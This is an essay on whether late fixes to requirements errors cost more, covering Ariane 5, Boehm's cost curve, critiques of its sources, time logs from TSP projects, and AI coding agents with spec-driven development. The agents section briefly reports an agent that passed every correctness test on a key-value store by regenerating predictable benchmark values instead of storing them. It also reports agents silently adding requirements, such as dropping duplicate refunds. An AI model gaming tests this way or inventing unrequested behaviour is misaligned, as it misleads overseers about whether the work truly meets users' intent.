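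The shutdown rule is a clearer requirements error. The Inquiry Board noted that the supplier was only following the specification, and saw a bias towards guarding against random failures. Shutting down a unit makes sense if its hardware has failed at random, because the backup can take over, but it doesn't help if both units run the same faulty program. Everyone wanted the rocket to keep its guidance, but the specification required the software to give it up.

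The overflow is harder to call an implementation defect in the strict sense, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements, so the code may not have violated any requirement. Many programmers would reply that guarding against overflow is part of their job whether or not a document mentions it.

The Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors" in the software, and said the reviews and tests had not included adequate analysis that could have detected the problem. "Requirements error" is therefore a defensible label, and probably the best single one for the shutdown rule, but it leaves out much of what went wrong. A study that allows only one primary cause per accident, as HSE's figures do, would have to choose among these causes, and the facts of this accident don't establish which one was primary.

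### Choosing cases and naming causes afterwards

Critics can object that investigators choose accidents because they were severe. A list of accidents leaves out the faulty specifications that never hurt anyone, so it can't show how dangerous a typical requirements error is. Suppose a company makes 1,000 requirements errors and 100 implementation defects, and each is equally likely to cause an accident. Requirements errors will then cause ten out of every eleven accidents without being any more dangerous. One reply is that a safety manager wants to prevent accidents, so that share matters whatever the reason for it. A better reply is that Lutz's study compares safety-related errors with others from the same projects and still finds that the safety-related ones more often started in the requirements.

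Hindsight is a more serious problem. Whoever classifies an accident already knows how it ended, and Prokop concedes that it is much easier to know what code to add after a mishap than to predict the failure. Even routine classification requires judgement. When Langenfeld and colleagues checked the Bosch classifications on 16 reports, the raters agreed on 75% of them. The Bosch team recorded the origin of each late error when they dealt with it, before the study began. This protects the data from the researchers' expectations, but the engineers still knew what had gone wrong.

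People can also name a missing requirement after almost any failure. In 2007 the navigation and communication systems of F-22 fighter jets failed as the jets crossed the International Date Line. Afterwards it was easy to write a requirement that calculations must allow for the date line. Prokop doubts that requirements in practice are ever detailed enough to prevent many such errors, and suggests that realistic testing might have been a better way to find this one.

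A fairer test is whether the team could reasonably have known about the requirement at the time. Prokop judged that in nine of the 55 incidents the team could not have discovered the problem with reasonable effort, but called this judgement highly subjective. All nine belong to the missing-code group, so removing them leaves 13 cases, only three more than the programming errors. The nine include both of the fatal missing-code incidents. Someone who thinks Boeing should have foreseen a faulty sensor on the 737 MAX would return 346 deaths to the missing-code count. Ariane 5 easily passes the test, since the partners knew the new rocket would fly a different trajectory and chose to leave it out of the requirements.

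Some requirements emerge even later than the prototypes that Boehm and Basili had in mind. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied problems on seven spacecraft that led engineers to change the software's requirements after launch. The earlier requirements were rarely incorrect, and most of the changes added new ones to handle rare events or make up for failing hardware. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, they argue that people keep discovering requirements into deployment and beyond, however good the early process was. Counting these additions as analysts' mistakes would inflate the number of requirements errors.

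## The case against the cost multiplier

Showing that late repairs cost 100 times more than early ones takes records of repair costs, not just examples of dangerous requirements errors, such as the loss of a rocket. Critics who looked for those records found very few. The best known of these critics is Laurent Bossavit, a software developer whose book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering* traces popular claims about programming to their sources. According to TechWell, Bossavit concluded that the evidence for Boehm's curve doesn't meet any reasonable standard of research, and that one study found a ratio of 2 to 1 in the opposite direction.

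### How course notes became an IBM study

A popular bar chart shows the relative cost of fixing a defect as 1 during design, 6.5 shortly before testing, 15 during testing and 100 after release. People usually credit it to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty* (2016), Bossavit, writing online as Morendil, traced the numbers to Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*, first published in 1982. Pressman wrote that the ratios came from actual cost data on large projects, but he cited only the notes for a 1981 course at the institute, which trained people and did not do research. The figure for defects found after release was 67 in the first edition and "between 60 and 100" in later ones, and it is unclear why it changed.

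The first people to repeat the numbers were careful about the source. A 1995 article by Van Megen and a colleague cited "course notes" as summarised by Pressman. Later writers left out both Pressman and the course. In 2006 Mukesh Soni wrote that the institute "has reported" that an error found after release costs up to 100 times more than one found during maintenance, which makes no sense because maintenance happens after release. A 2014 conference paper credited the institute's researchers with a new ratio of 200 to 1, supposedly from 2009. It cited the IBM white paper that advertises savings of that size, but the white paper took the ratio from Boehm and Papaccio's 1988 article.

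Deloitte's *Your bad requirements are costing you money* uses the chart to argue that companies lose money through poor requirements. But the chart has no figure for fixing a requirements error while the team is still writing the requirements, because its cheapest repair takes place during design. Even if every number were right, the chart couldn't be used to calculate the cost multiplier that Deloitte's argument needs.

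The data behind the chart may have existed, but nobody can check how IBM counted costs or which projects it included. One reader told Bossavit that he had once had IBM reports with ratios of the same order of magnitude, and that rival computer makers had compared notes on such things in the 1970s. Bossavit asked to see the reports, and the reader posted no reply. Hillel Wayne, a programmer who teaches formal methods, goes further than this evidence when he writes in *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (Computer Things, 2021) that as far as anybody knows the chart is completely made up.

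According to Bossavit, the seventh edition of Pressman's textbook (2010) replaces the ratios with an average cost of $977 per defect, based partly on figures from before 1977. One study behind those figures didn't separate defect fixes from other changes to the software, so its data can't show what fixing defects cost.

### Charts that changed as people copied them

Bossavit found a stranger case in a chart that Robert Grady presented at a 1999 conference. As *Diseased disciplines* explains, Grady's chart has one bar for each activity in which a defect can arise: specification, design, coding and testing. Each bar shows how much more it costs to fix such a defect after release than soon after it arises. Writers who cite Grady print a different chart, with one bar for each phase in which somebody might find a requirements error.

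Grady's version is closer to the claim that requirements errors are the costliest, because it compares defects of different origins. But in a 1989 article, Grady admitted that his study "didn't accurately record the engineering times to fix the defects", so he used averages from several other studies. Bossavit infers that the 1999 slides summarise the same work. If so, the chart mostly repeats what earlier authors had reported and shouldn't count as new evidence.

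Graham Lee had reprinted another well-known table, from McConnell's *Code Complete*, in his own book. In the table, an architecture defect that costs $1,000 to fix straight away costs $15,000 in system test. McConnell labels the table "hard data" and lists several sources. After reading Bossavit, Lee tried to rebuild the table from those sources, and in SICPers' *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development* he reports that he couldn't. One source gave only budget overruns. Another gave the cost of changes, many of which have nothing to do with defects. A third said that later studies had confirmed the results from GTE, TRW and IBM, but the "later" article it cited took its numbers from the same three companies. Lee couldn't find one of the listed books. He showed that the sources he could check don't support the table, which doesn't prove that its numbers are wrong.

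Lee's search also casts doubt on the Hughes Aircraft report, which otherwise looks like the best of the older evidence. Menzies and colleagues read its tables as comparing the phase in which a defect arose with the phase in which the team removed it. Lee thinks they compare the phase of detection with the phase of repair. If he is right, no cost multiplier can be calculated from them. When he arranged the figures like McConnell's table anyway, the costs went up and down, and in almost every row a fix in system test cost more than one in maintenance. Defects that the company fixed without delay took 0.36 days each in requirements analysis and 2 days each in functional testing. Fixes may therefore cost more during testing even when the defect is new.

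One source on McConnell's list does support a high ratio. The 2002 report on workshops with industry experts, which contains the figures from Toshiba and IBM, gives 100 to 1 as a usable rule of thumb for severe defects, but only in projects with a clearly defined release. For defects that weren't severe, it gives a ratio of about 2 to 1.

NASA's 2004 study, by Stecklein and colleagues, has a similar weakness in its review of earlier work. It lists nine sources as studies of how much software errors cost at each phase. Menzies and colleagues looked up all nine and found that only Boehm's 1981 book rested on data from real projects.

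| What the source's figures rest on | Cost of fixing a requirements error in testing (requirements phase = 1) |
|---|---|
| Data from several projects (Boehm) | 50 |
| Extrapolation from the defect counts of one project | 51 |
| Made-up examples (four entries) | 40, 40, 75 and 250 |
| A pen-and-paper exercise | 50 |
| Nothing stated | 1,000 |
| Unknown, because the bibliography has no entry for it | 37 |

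Several of these figures are close to Boehm's, but people who already knew his curve may have chosen examples that fit it. The highest figure has no stated source. Stecklein and colleagues made their own estimates by other methods, so these problems affect their review of the literature more than their results for spacecraft and aircraft.

Tracing citations shows that a claim cited hundreds of times depends on a handful of old company reports, but it can't show that late repairs are cheap. Menzies and colleagues reached the same view after their own search, in which nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related articles.

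### How fixed costs can create a multiplier

The cost per defect can rise in accurate records even when repairs don't get harder. In *Software Quality Metrics*, Capers Jones (2012) illustrates this with six rounds of testing. In each round, writing the tests takes 16.5 hours and running them takes 9.9 hours, however many defects they find, and every repair takes five hours. The table converts his dollar figures into hours.

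| Round of testing | Defects found | Preparing and running tests (hours) | Repairs (hours) | Total hours per defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | 50 | 26.4 | 250 | 5.5 |
| Function test | 20 | 26.4 | 100 | 6.3 |
| Regression test | 10 | 26.4 | 50 | 7.6 |
| Performance test | 5 | 26.4 | 25 | 10.3 |
| System test | 3 | 26.4 | 15 | 13.8 |
| Acceptance test | 1 | 26.4 | 5 | 31.4 |

In Capers Jones's example, the cost per defect rises almost sixfold only because later rounds of testing find fewer defects. He blames this arithmetic for what he calls the urban legend that late fixes cost 100 times more. He adds that timed studies of repairs show little variation from the start of a project to the end, with some exceptions, but he doesn't name them. His example can't account for a hundredfold increase unless late tests cost far more or find far fewer defects than he assumes. It could account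 for the fivefold or tenfold increases that people report for smaller projects.

He also notes that many companies don't record defects until testing starts. These companies have no figures for early repairs of requirements errors, so they can't calculate a cost multiplier for those errors.

### Fix times in 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues criticised the old data and also tested the delayed issue effect on new data. They started with 212 projects completed between 2006 and 2014 and dropped 41 that had fewer than 30 defects. The remaining 171 included banking systems, online shops, medical devices and aviation software, mostly from the United States and Mexico. All the teams used the Team Software Process (TSP), a method in which developers plan their work in detail, review it at every stage and log their time. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which developed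 TSP, collected the records. Two of the four authors worked there, as they disclose in the paper.

Developers timed each task, excluding interruptions. A half-hour review by three people counted as 90 minutes. A defect was any change needed to make a piece of work correct after its author had finished it. A spelling mistake counted if a reviewer found it, but not if the author noticed it while still writing. For each defect, the developer logged its type, when the team found it, the phases in which it arose and was removed, and an estimate of the time it took to find and fix. A trained coach checked the records before sending them to the institute.

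The researchers divided all the time spent on each review or test task by the number of defects it removed, rather than using these estimates.

They then grouped the defects by the phase in which they arose and, within each group, by the phase in which the team removed them. They ranked the removal phases in each group with the Scott-Knott procedure, which splits the phases into a faster and a slower set at the point where the averages differ most. It keeps the split only if the difference is statistically significant with 99% confidence and large enough that a random fix from the slower set takes longer than one from the faster set at least 60% of the time. The procedure repeats this on each set until no split meets both conditions, and phases that it can't separate get the same rank.

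The table gives the results for defects that arose in the requirements phase and in coding. Nine out of ten fixes took no longer than the time in the 90th percentile columns.

| Phase of removal | Requirements errors: median (minutes) | Requirements errors: 90th percentile | Coding defects: median (minutes) | Coding defects: 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 | – | – |
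| Requirements inspection | 12 | 40 | – | – |
| Design review | 10 | 34 | – | – |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 | – | – |
| Code review | – | – | 10 | 35 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 | 10 | 32 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 | 12 | 45 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 | 14 | 58 |
| System test | 24 | 126 | 13 | 47 |
| Acceptance test | – | – | 16 | 60 |

The median time to fix a requirements error fell between requirements review and design inspection, was only 10 minutes in unit testing, rose to 33 minutes in integration testing and then fell again. All eight removal phases received the same rank, as did all six for coding defects. The study's only exception was planning defects, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix in requirements review and 24 in unit testing.

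Menzies and colleagues found no consistent growth in fix times, and nothing like Boehm's curve. They counted a delayed issue effect only when the fix time in one phase exceeded the sum of the times in all earlier phases. Times that double at every phase would barely meet this definition, since 8 is more than 1 + 2 + 4. For requirements errors, the median fix time in system test was 24 minutes, and it would have had to exceed 100 minutes to meet the definition.

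This is good evidence against a law that multiplies costs at every phase, but weaker evidence that delay makes no difference, because fix times varied so much that even a real increase would be hard to detect. For requirements errors removed in system test, the middle half of the times spanned 108 minutes, more than four times the median. The slowest tenth of fixes took at least 42 minutes in requirements review and at least 126 in system test, but the ranking procedure didn't distinguish this threefold rise from chance.

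The results also leave open whether requirements errors take longer to deal with than coding defects. In system test, the median requirements error took almost twice as long as the median coding defect (24 minutes against 13), and at the 90th percentile it took 2.7 times as long. In unit testing, the two hardly differed. The researchers ranked each phase of origin separately and never tested one against another, so the study doesn't show whether the gap in system test is statistically significant.

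They divided each test task's time equally among the defects it removed, which may have narrowed that gap. Suppose a test task at the online shop takes 100 minutes and removes ten defects. One is a wrong refund rule that takes 91 minutes to fix, and the other nine are coding slips that take a minute each. Each defect gets a fix time of ten minutes, so the requirements error looks no harder to fix than a typing mistake. Dividing by the number of defects can also exaggerate differences, as in Capers Jones's example. If the later test tasks found fewer defects, this should have inflated the multiplier, which makes the flat results more convincing as evidence against Boehm.

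### What the logs leave out

The data stop before customers start using the software. Menzies and colleagues reply that the classic charts show costs rising steeply even before delivery, fortyfold by acceptance testing in one and a hundredfold in another. If those charts were right, at least the start of the rise should appear in these projects, and it doesn't. This is a fair reply to Boehm's curve, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump at release, when a repair may involve refunds, help pages, retraining and thousands of installed copies.

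Derek Jones, who has collected hundreds of data sets on software engineering, thinks that whether the cost of a fix jumps depends on the product. Jones (2018) writes in *Another question* that software that is cheap to run is generally cheap to fix, but repairs get expensive when they need costly hardware or when many devices are already in use. A fault in a shop's website can be fixed by releasing one new version, but if the same fault is in a device with no internet connection, customers may have to post the device back.

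The projects were also small. The median project lasted 61 days, had a team of six and produced about 4,200 lines of code, so a requirements error found at the end had usually existed for less than two months. Boehm and Basili had already suggested a ratio of about 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems, including repairs after delivery, so the two- to threefold rises in the requirements data aren't far from what they would have predicted. At Bosch, requirements errors found in system testing took an average of 20 hours to fix, in a project that ran for more than four years. The Bosch team also counted time spent repairing the consequences, and a few very slow repairs affect an average more than a median. Even so, the difference between 20 hours and 24 minutes suggests that the two studies covered very different kinds of repair.

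Menzies and colleagues tried to analyze particular kinds of project separately, but the largest subsets contained only 17 and 12 projects. None of the subsets showed exponential growth, but all were too small to support a conclusion. The researchers therefore don't rule out the effect in very large, complex or safety-critical systems.

Close monitoring may also have kept the cost of late repairs low. TSP teams review their own work and each other's before testing, and they removed 44% of their defects before coding began. A team that skips these reviews could leave larger mistakes for the testers to find. Menzies and colleagues argue that TSP mainly improves record-keeping and isn't radical enough to eliminate such a widespread problem. However, they accept that teams that choose TSP probably differ from other teams, and they make no claims about projects that don't use it.

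Many of the projects also did little requirements work. The paper lists the first and last phases of 148 projects, of which 67 began with requirements and the rest with design. Some of the teams that began with design would have received their requirements from others. If those requirements were wrong, the team might have recorded the error as one that arose before development, which the study groups separately. The median for that group also barely rose, from 10 minutes in design inspection to 11 in system test.

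Some requirements errors may never reach a defect log. Suppose the shop's owner tries the refund page just before launch and sees that it withholds the delivery charge. The developers followed the specification, so they may record this as a change request, and the hours then count as development rather than repair. The paper doesn't discuss change requests, so it is hard to say how often this happened. It gives figures for design and coding defects removed in acceptance testing but none for requirements errors, which means that fewer than 30 requirements errors were removed in that phase. That is surprisingly few, because acceptance testing is when customers check whether they got what they wanted.

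Conversely, the logs contain many defects that few people would call costly. About a quarter of the fixes were to documentation, such as comments and messages. The researchers did not separate defects by severity, so a misspelled heading in a requirements document counts as much as a missing refund rule. This matters because the 2002 workshops found a large increase only for severe defects.

### A slow rise in a safety-critical project

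Derek Jones found a modest delay effect in the CESAW data set, which also comes from the Software Engineering Institute and covers 45 TSP projects. Jones and Nichols (2021), in *The CESAW dataset*, describe one of them, project 615, as a safety-critical system that one organisation developed from start to finish, with a lot of requirements work. CESAW is not fully independent of the data in the study of 171 projects, because both data sets come from the same repository and Nichols worked on both.

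In Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Derek Jones plots how long about 7,000 defects from project 615 took to fix against the number of phases between when each defect arose and when it was found. Fix time rises roughly with the square root of that number, so a defect found nine phases later takes about three times as long to fix as one found a single phase later. If fix time doubled with every phase, it would take 256 times as long.

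He made some simplifying choices, such as treating every pair of neighbouring phases as equally far apart. A more sophisticated model might change the shape of the curve, but he thinks it would probably still rise. Many of the fixes took less than five minutes. The project was safety-critical, so the developers had to record every mistake, including small ones that other teams would have fixed without writing anything down.

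The rise is about as large as the one across the 171 projects, where the median for requirements errors went from 13 minutes to 24 or 33. A small trend is probably easier to see in a single project with thousands of defects and one way of working. But the plot combines defects of every origin, so it can't show whether requirements errors take longer to fix than others.

It also doesn't show that the delay itself made the repairs slower. A reader of *Diseased disciplines* pointed out that bugs which stay hidden for a long time tend to be in complicated code, where any repair takes longer. An error in a simple sum shows up the first time the program runs, while an error in a sum shared between several processors may cause a failure only rarely. The second error would have taken longer to fix even if it had been found on the first day. The same could be true of requirements errors, since a contradiction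 between two distant pages is hard both to notice and to resolve. If so, the multiplier exaggerates how much a team would save by finding the same errors earlier.

Early detection also has costs. Derek Jones observes that people who won't read a requirements document may be happy to try a working program, and that some coding mistakes only appear when the parts run together. A company could pay for weeks of early review and still miss errors that customers would quickly find by using the program.

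### Safety engineers answer Bossavit

In 2018, members of a system safety mailing list discussed Bossavit's book, and several defended the idea that late repairs cost more. Their arguments mostly concern how to act when the evidence is poor.

Peter Ladkin (2018), in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, agrees that nobody has proved the claim, but thinks a rough number is better than none. He reasons that one change to the requirements causes some number of changes to the design, each of these causes some number of changes to the code, and each of those causes some number of changes to the tests. He treats the three numbers as roughly equal, and recalls that Boehm put the number at 4.6, while others have said 10.

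This clearly explains why costs might multiply, but the result depends heavily on the number of changes at each step. With 4.6 changes at each of three steps, one changed requirement leads to about 97 changed tests, close to Boehm's hundredfold increase. With 10 it leads to 1,000, and with 2 it leads to only eight. The median fix time for requirements errors in the 171 projects rose about 2.5 times between requirements review and integration test, or about 1.4 times per step over three steps. More changes also don't always take proportionally more hours, because a programmer with modern tools can often make the same change in many places at once.

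Olwen Morgan's *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (2018) objects that a claim can be unproven without being false, and that anyone who questions published results should document the flaws in each study. Morgan's *Big claims and duff data* (2018) gives an example from a telecoms company, where a code-checking tool found an error that testing had missed. The company's accountants said the error would have cost £6.3 million to fix after deployment. The distinction between false and unproven is right, and it applies to Bossavit's work on citations. It has less force against Menzies and colleagues, who looked for large increases before delivery and didn't find them. The £6.3 million is an estimate for a repair that was never needed, and it concerns an error in code.

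In *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (2018), Les Chambers, who hadn't read Bossavit's book, worries that debunking the rule will make it harder to get money for safety work. He asks whether anyone would want to debug a Mars lander from millions of miles away, with billions at stake, when a few million dollars would have paid for independent checks beforehand. That is a good reason to check a lander, but it depends on the cost of losing the spacecraft. The checks could be worth the money even if late repairs to the software took no longer than early ones.

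Chambers also says that a company can measure its own multiplier, as long as it compares similar systems built by the same people with the same process. He did this for years in fixed-price development, where a firm that misjudges its costs goes out of business. Derek Jones, who recommends Bossavit's book, wants data from many kinds of organisation to find out which ratios apply where. Both would presumably accept that the shop and the Mars lander have different multipliers.

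Wayne accepts Bossavit's work on the citations but still leans towards thinking late bugs cost more. He cites research by Dewayne Perry in which the bugs that took six days or more to fix included interference between features and slow overall system performance. Wayne thinks such problems are easier to catch in requirements and design than in code, though he admits he hasn't checked these papers for major mistakes. If he is right, a few errors of particular kinds account for most of the expense, and the median cost of a fix would not reflect them.

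### What engineers believe

The belief that requirements errors are expensive is much stronger than the evidence for a fixed multiplier. Menzies and colleagues changed the mind of Greg Wilson, who had taught Boehm's curve for more than twenty years. He then checked the four undergraduate software engineering textbooks he still owned, and all of them taught that costs rise exponentially.

Menzies and colleagues recruited professional and open-source developers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and screened them with a test of basic terms and technology. The developers used their own experience to rate their agreement with eleven supposed laws of software engineering from one to five. Between 12 and 18 people rated each law. Glass's law about requirements errors was the only one with a median agreement of five, and the developers gave it a median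 of four out of five for how widely it applies. The laws that missing requirements are the hardest to fix and that inspections can remove 90% of defects each had a median agreement of four.

Researchers on the programme committees of two software engineering conferences also mostly agreed. Those who did not agree said that changing requirements can be expensive, but that the expense depends on how the team works and how easily the system's architecture adapts. Royce's missile-defence project suggested something similar in the 1990s.

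Menzies and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to remember cases that fit existing beliefs. They cite a survey of 564 Microsoft developers, whose beliefs about programming came mainly from personal experience and did not always match the evidence from their own projects. Also, the sixteen people who rated the law were recruited online and can't represent a whole profession. But the law is about errors found in production, and the records of the 171 projects end before production begins, so these sixteen people may have been remembering repairs that the study never measured.

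## Two views of requirements errors when AI agents write the code

Boehm's curve, the Bosch study and the records of the 171 projects all describe people who wrote and repaired code by hand. Agents have made much of that work far quicker. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), an agent replaced a major dependency of a small text-indexing program in about 15 minutes. The agent also found a conflict in the specification that needed a person's judgment.

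Some people think the specification is now the main source of cost in software development, because AI agents have made almost everything else cheap. Others think requirements errors have become cheap too, because a team can build the wrong thing, see that it's wrong and throw it away at little cost.

### Why a proof of correctness isn't enough

Krentsel and colleagues, who work at UC Berkeley, give the most developed argument for concentrating on the specification. They describe programming as a loop. An agent receives some requirements and a model of the environment, meaning the assumed workload, machines and failures. It writes an implementation, and an evaluator accepts it or sends it back with feedback. The evaluator can be a set of tests, a review or a mathematical proof. The loop ends when

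E(P, R, M) = pass

where E is the evaluator, P the implementation, R the requirements and M the model of the environment. During a run the agent changes only P.

Three things can go wrong. The evaluator may accept code that breaks a requirement, usually because no test covers the case. A sound proof rules this out, since it covers every case the model allows. The requirements may also differ from the intent, and the model may differ from the real world. The loop checks for neither of these gaps, because it takes R and M as given. An agent could prove that the shop's code follows "Refund the price of the goods" for every possible order, and the shop would still keep the delivery charge.

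Krentsel and colleagues illustrate this with a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. An agent assigned to make one faster produced a version with a sixfold speedup that passed every correctness test. The benchmark used predictable values, so the agent's version regenerated them on request instead of storing them. Nobody had specified that a store must keep what its users put in it, and the researchers admit that they hadn't thought to.

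A human expert would probably have rejected that design as absurd. Agents can't reliably apply this common sense, and they try far more candidates against the evaluator than a person could, so they are more likely to find gaps in the requirements. They also add requirements of their own. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that silently drops duplicate refund requests. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) also warns that agents infer requirements nobody intended when a constraint is missing or ambiguous. Adding more reviewing agents doesn't solve this if they all read the same faulty specification.

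The gap can close completely in a small, fixed problem, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Krentsel and colleagues think nobody can certify that it is closed for software in a changing world, because people can't state everything they know, and they revise what they want when they see the result. Someone with the authority to decide what the software should do therefore has to keep answering questions. They expect human judgment to become the scarce resource, because a company can buy more computing power but can't give the shop owner more hours to answer questions.

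Brooker (2026) also expects development to become specification-driven, and gives people the job of settling conflicts between requirements. O'Reilly's *ai code review only catches half of your bugs* offers a simpler reason for starting with requirements, which is that if you build the wrong thing, you have to tear it apart and rebuild it. That reason is weaker than it used to be because agents can rebuild software cheaply.

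### Build it, look at it, discard it

Long analysis before coding made sense when changes were expensive. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report on AI-assisted development, argues that where requirements only become clear in use, teams should now discover them by trying working software instead of predicting them in advance. Teams used to draw sketches because working prototypes cost too much. A prototype now costs as little as a sketch, so the shop's analyst could show the owner three working refund pages in one morning and ask which is right.

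This fits Boehm's observation that requirements often change during a project. In a passage quoted in *Fragments* (2026), Kent Beck, who created Extreme Programming, calls it bizarre to assume that nobody will learn anything during implementation that would change the specification. Krentsel and colleagues agree that people often discover what they want only by using the software, which complicates citing them in favour of writing everything down first.

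*Disposable Implementations* (2026) takes the idea furthest by asking whether agents could generate a fresh implementation for each change from preserved requirements, tests, interface contracts and operational records, instead of editing the old code. Correcting a mistaken requirement would then take one more regeneration.

The weak point is errors that nobody notices by looking at the software. The owner will spot a missing delivery charge on a refund page, but will discover the gift-card problem only by trying an order paid partly by gift card. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* makes an exception for such hidden assumptions and predicts that cheap code will make them more common. The exception is large, because missing requirements already seem to be the most frequently reported kind of requirements error.

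### A worked example of the costs

Both views can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose agents make rework and coding repairs a hundred times faster but save no time on human judgment, meaning here the work of finding out what the owner wants and getting everyone to agree.

| Illustrative figures (hours) | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Late requirements error: rework | 100 | 1 |
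| Late requirements error: human judgment | 10 | 10 |
| Late requirements error: total | 110 | 11 |
| Coding defect | 10 | 0.1 |
| Requirements error divided by coding defect | 11 | 110 |

A late requirements error takes a tenth as long to fix, but its repair time relative to that of a coding defect rises tenfold. Judgment grows from 9% to 91% of the time spent fixing the requirements error. In a project with 20 late requirements errors and 80 coding defects, total repair time drops from 3,000 hours to 228, and the share due to requirements errors rises from 73% to 96%. A manager who wants to know where the remaining hours go should look at the specification, though requirements errors are now somewhat less of a threat to the budget.

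The ratio of 110 compares two kinds of defect, so it isn't a multiplier for late repair. Suppose that deciding the refund rule takes ten hours whether it's done early or late, and that a late repair needs one hour of rework while an early one needs none. The multiplier then falls from 11 to 1.1, and the delayed issue effect almost disappears. If seeing a working page also cuts the decision to five hours, the late repair takes six hours, compared with ten for the early one.

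These results depend on the assumptions, especially that coding repairs need almost no human time. If each repair made with agents also needs an hour of human review, the requirements error takes 12 hours to repair and the coding defect 1.1, a ratio of about 11, the same as before agents. The single hour of rework is also a guess, which experiments can test by giving agents a requirement late. The project totals depend on how often agents fail because of the requirements and how often because of their own code.

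### What a new version can't undo

The model includes only the hours spent on code and decisions, so it works best before launch. After launch, a wrong requirement has effects that a new version of the program doesn't undo.

Stored data is one of them. An agent can rewrite the shop's refund code in an hour, but that won't recover the delivery charges if nobody stored them.

Other systems may also depend on the old behaviour. The accounts rely on refunds being equal to the price of the goods, and a delivery partner may have built software around that rule. *Disposable Implementations* describes a related danger, in which agents regenerate a service to change how it handles failed transactions. The old code contained a safeguard that somebody had added after a problem in production, but none of the preserved documents mentioned it, so the new version leaves it out. Discarding code is only safe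 if everything worth keeping is recorded somewhere else, and producing that record can take a lot of work. *The spec driven development triangle* (Breunig, 2026) surveys early projects that had agents rebuild existing software, all of which relied on large existing test suites, such as those for Python and C.

Requirements errors can also harm users. Suppose the wrong rule runs for three months and affects 2,000 customers. If staff spend three minutes on each, that takes 100 hours, which offsets the rework that the agents saved. Any lost customers or legal claims would add to the loss, and in a medical device or an aircraft, rebuilding the software would not make up for the damage.

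Krentsel and colleagues therefore suggest limiting agents to reversible actions when nobody is available to answer a question, and requiring explicit approval for anything irreversible. They also recommend releasing changes to a small group first. In the shop example, the agent could experiment freely with the look of the refund page but would have to ask the owner before moving any money.

### Tools that put the specification first

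Many developers have responded to agents by writing more down. In spec-driven development, a written specification guides the agent's work. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes three levels. A team may write a specification for one task and then drop it, keep it to guide later changes, or treat it as the source and never edit the code by hand.

Microsoft (2026) describes its open-source Spec Kit as a way to turn requirements into plans, tasks and validation steps for a coding agent. Amazon's Kiro produces separate documents for requirements, design and tasks. OpenSpec writes a specification for each change and then merges it into a lasting description of the feature. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports finding specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, nearly all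 of them first added in 2025 or later.

They also interviewed 21 practitioners and closely examined 266 active repositories. Developers mostly used the method for large new features and skipped it for bugs and small changes. The makers of these tools generally want a specification to describe what to build, not how to build it, but an estimated 77.6% of the specifications contained implementation details. Some of that detail helps an agent that doesn't know the company's systems, but it could also make a requirement too narrow.

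A specification written before the code doesn't necessarily record anyone's intent. In Agarwal and colleagues' interviews, agents drafted most specifications, and most people who used the tools but didn't build them read only part of the drafts or had other agents review them. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 prompts asking an agent to write a specification, with a median length of 120 words. The shortest was "you can write the spec". If the same agent writes the specification, code and tests, one misunderstanding can end up in all three. But some developers found that correcting an agent's draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided, which is an easy way to find a missing requirement.

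### Whether better specifications help agents

The most direct evidence comes from *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which scored the specifications and plans in 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, including completeness and lack of ambiguity. In the top-scoring third of repositories, 11.8% of commits (saved changes to the code) were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third.

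This large apparent benefit may have other explanations. The better-specified projects had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 for the others, and large, well-run projects may write better documents. They also made about twice as many commits, so they may have fixed just as many bugs in total. An automated code checker found 0.235 and 0.248 bugs per thousand lines in the two groups, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers identified bug fixes from the opening words of commit messages, which rarely show whether a requirement or the code was at fault.

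Controlled comparisons avoid some of these problems. *WiseSpec*, the requirements-driven system, beat three other coding agents on all six combinations of benchmark and model, using 100 tasks from each benchmark. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent explores an existing program and writes down its behaviour before another agent builds a replacement. This improved coverage of the program's behaviour by 9.4–18.5% over agents that started coding directly. But the agent can run the old program to settle any doubt about what it does, while the shop's owner is harder to consult and may not know the answer.

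Larger claims have less evidence behind them. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) cites other studies for error reductions of up to 50%, but calls the field nascent. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that explicit plans can help agents resolve issues, but poor plans can hinder them.

Most of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study thought specifications made agents more reliable, although they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that specification-first work used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long. After months, the team couldn't prove that the code was any better. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the developer thinking about the goal, whether or not the agent reads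 the specification. They propose testing this by having developers write a specification and then withholding it from the agent.

### Much more code, a few more releases

If agents have made code easy to produce and something else now limits progress, finished software should increase more slowly than code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

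| What developers produced | Output with AI tools (without them = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
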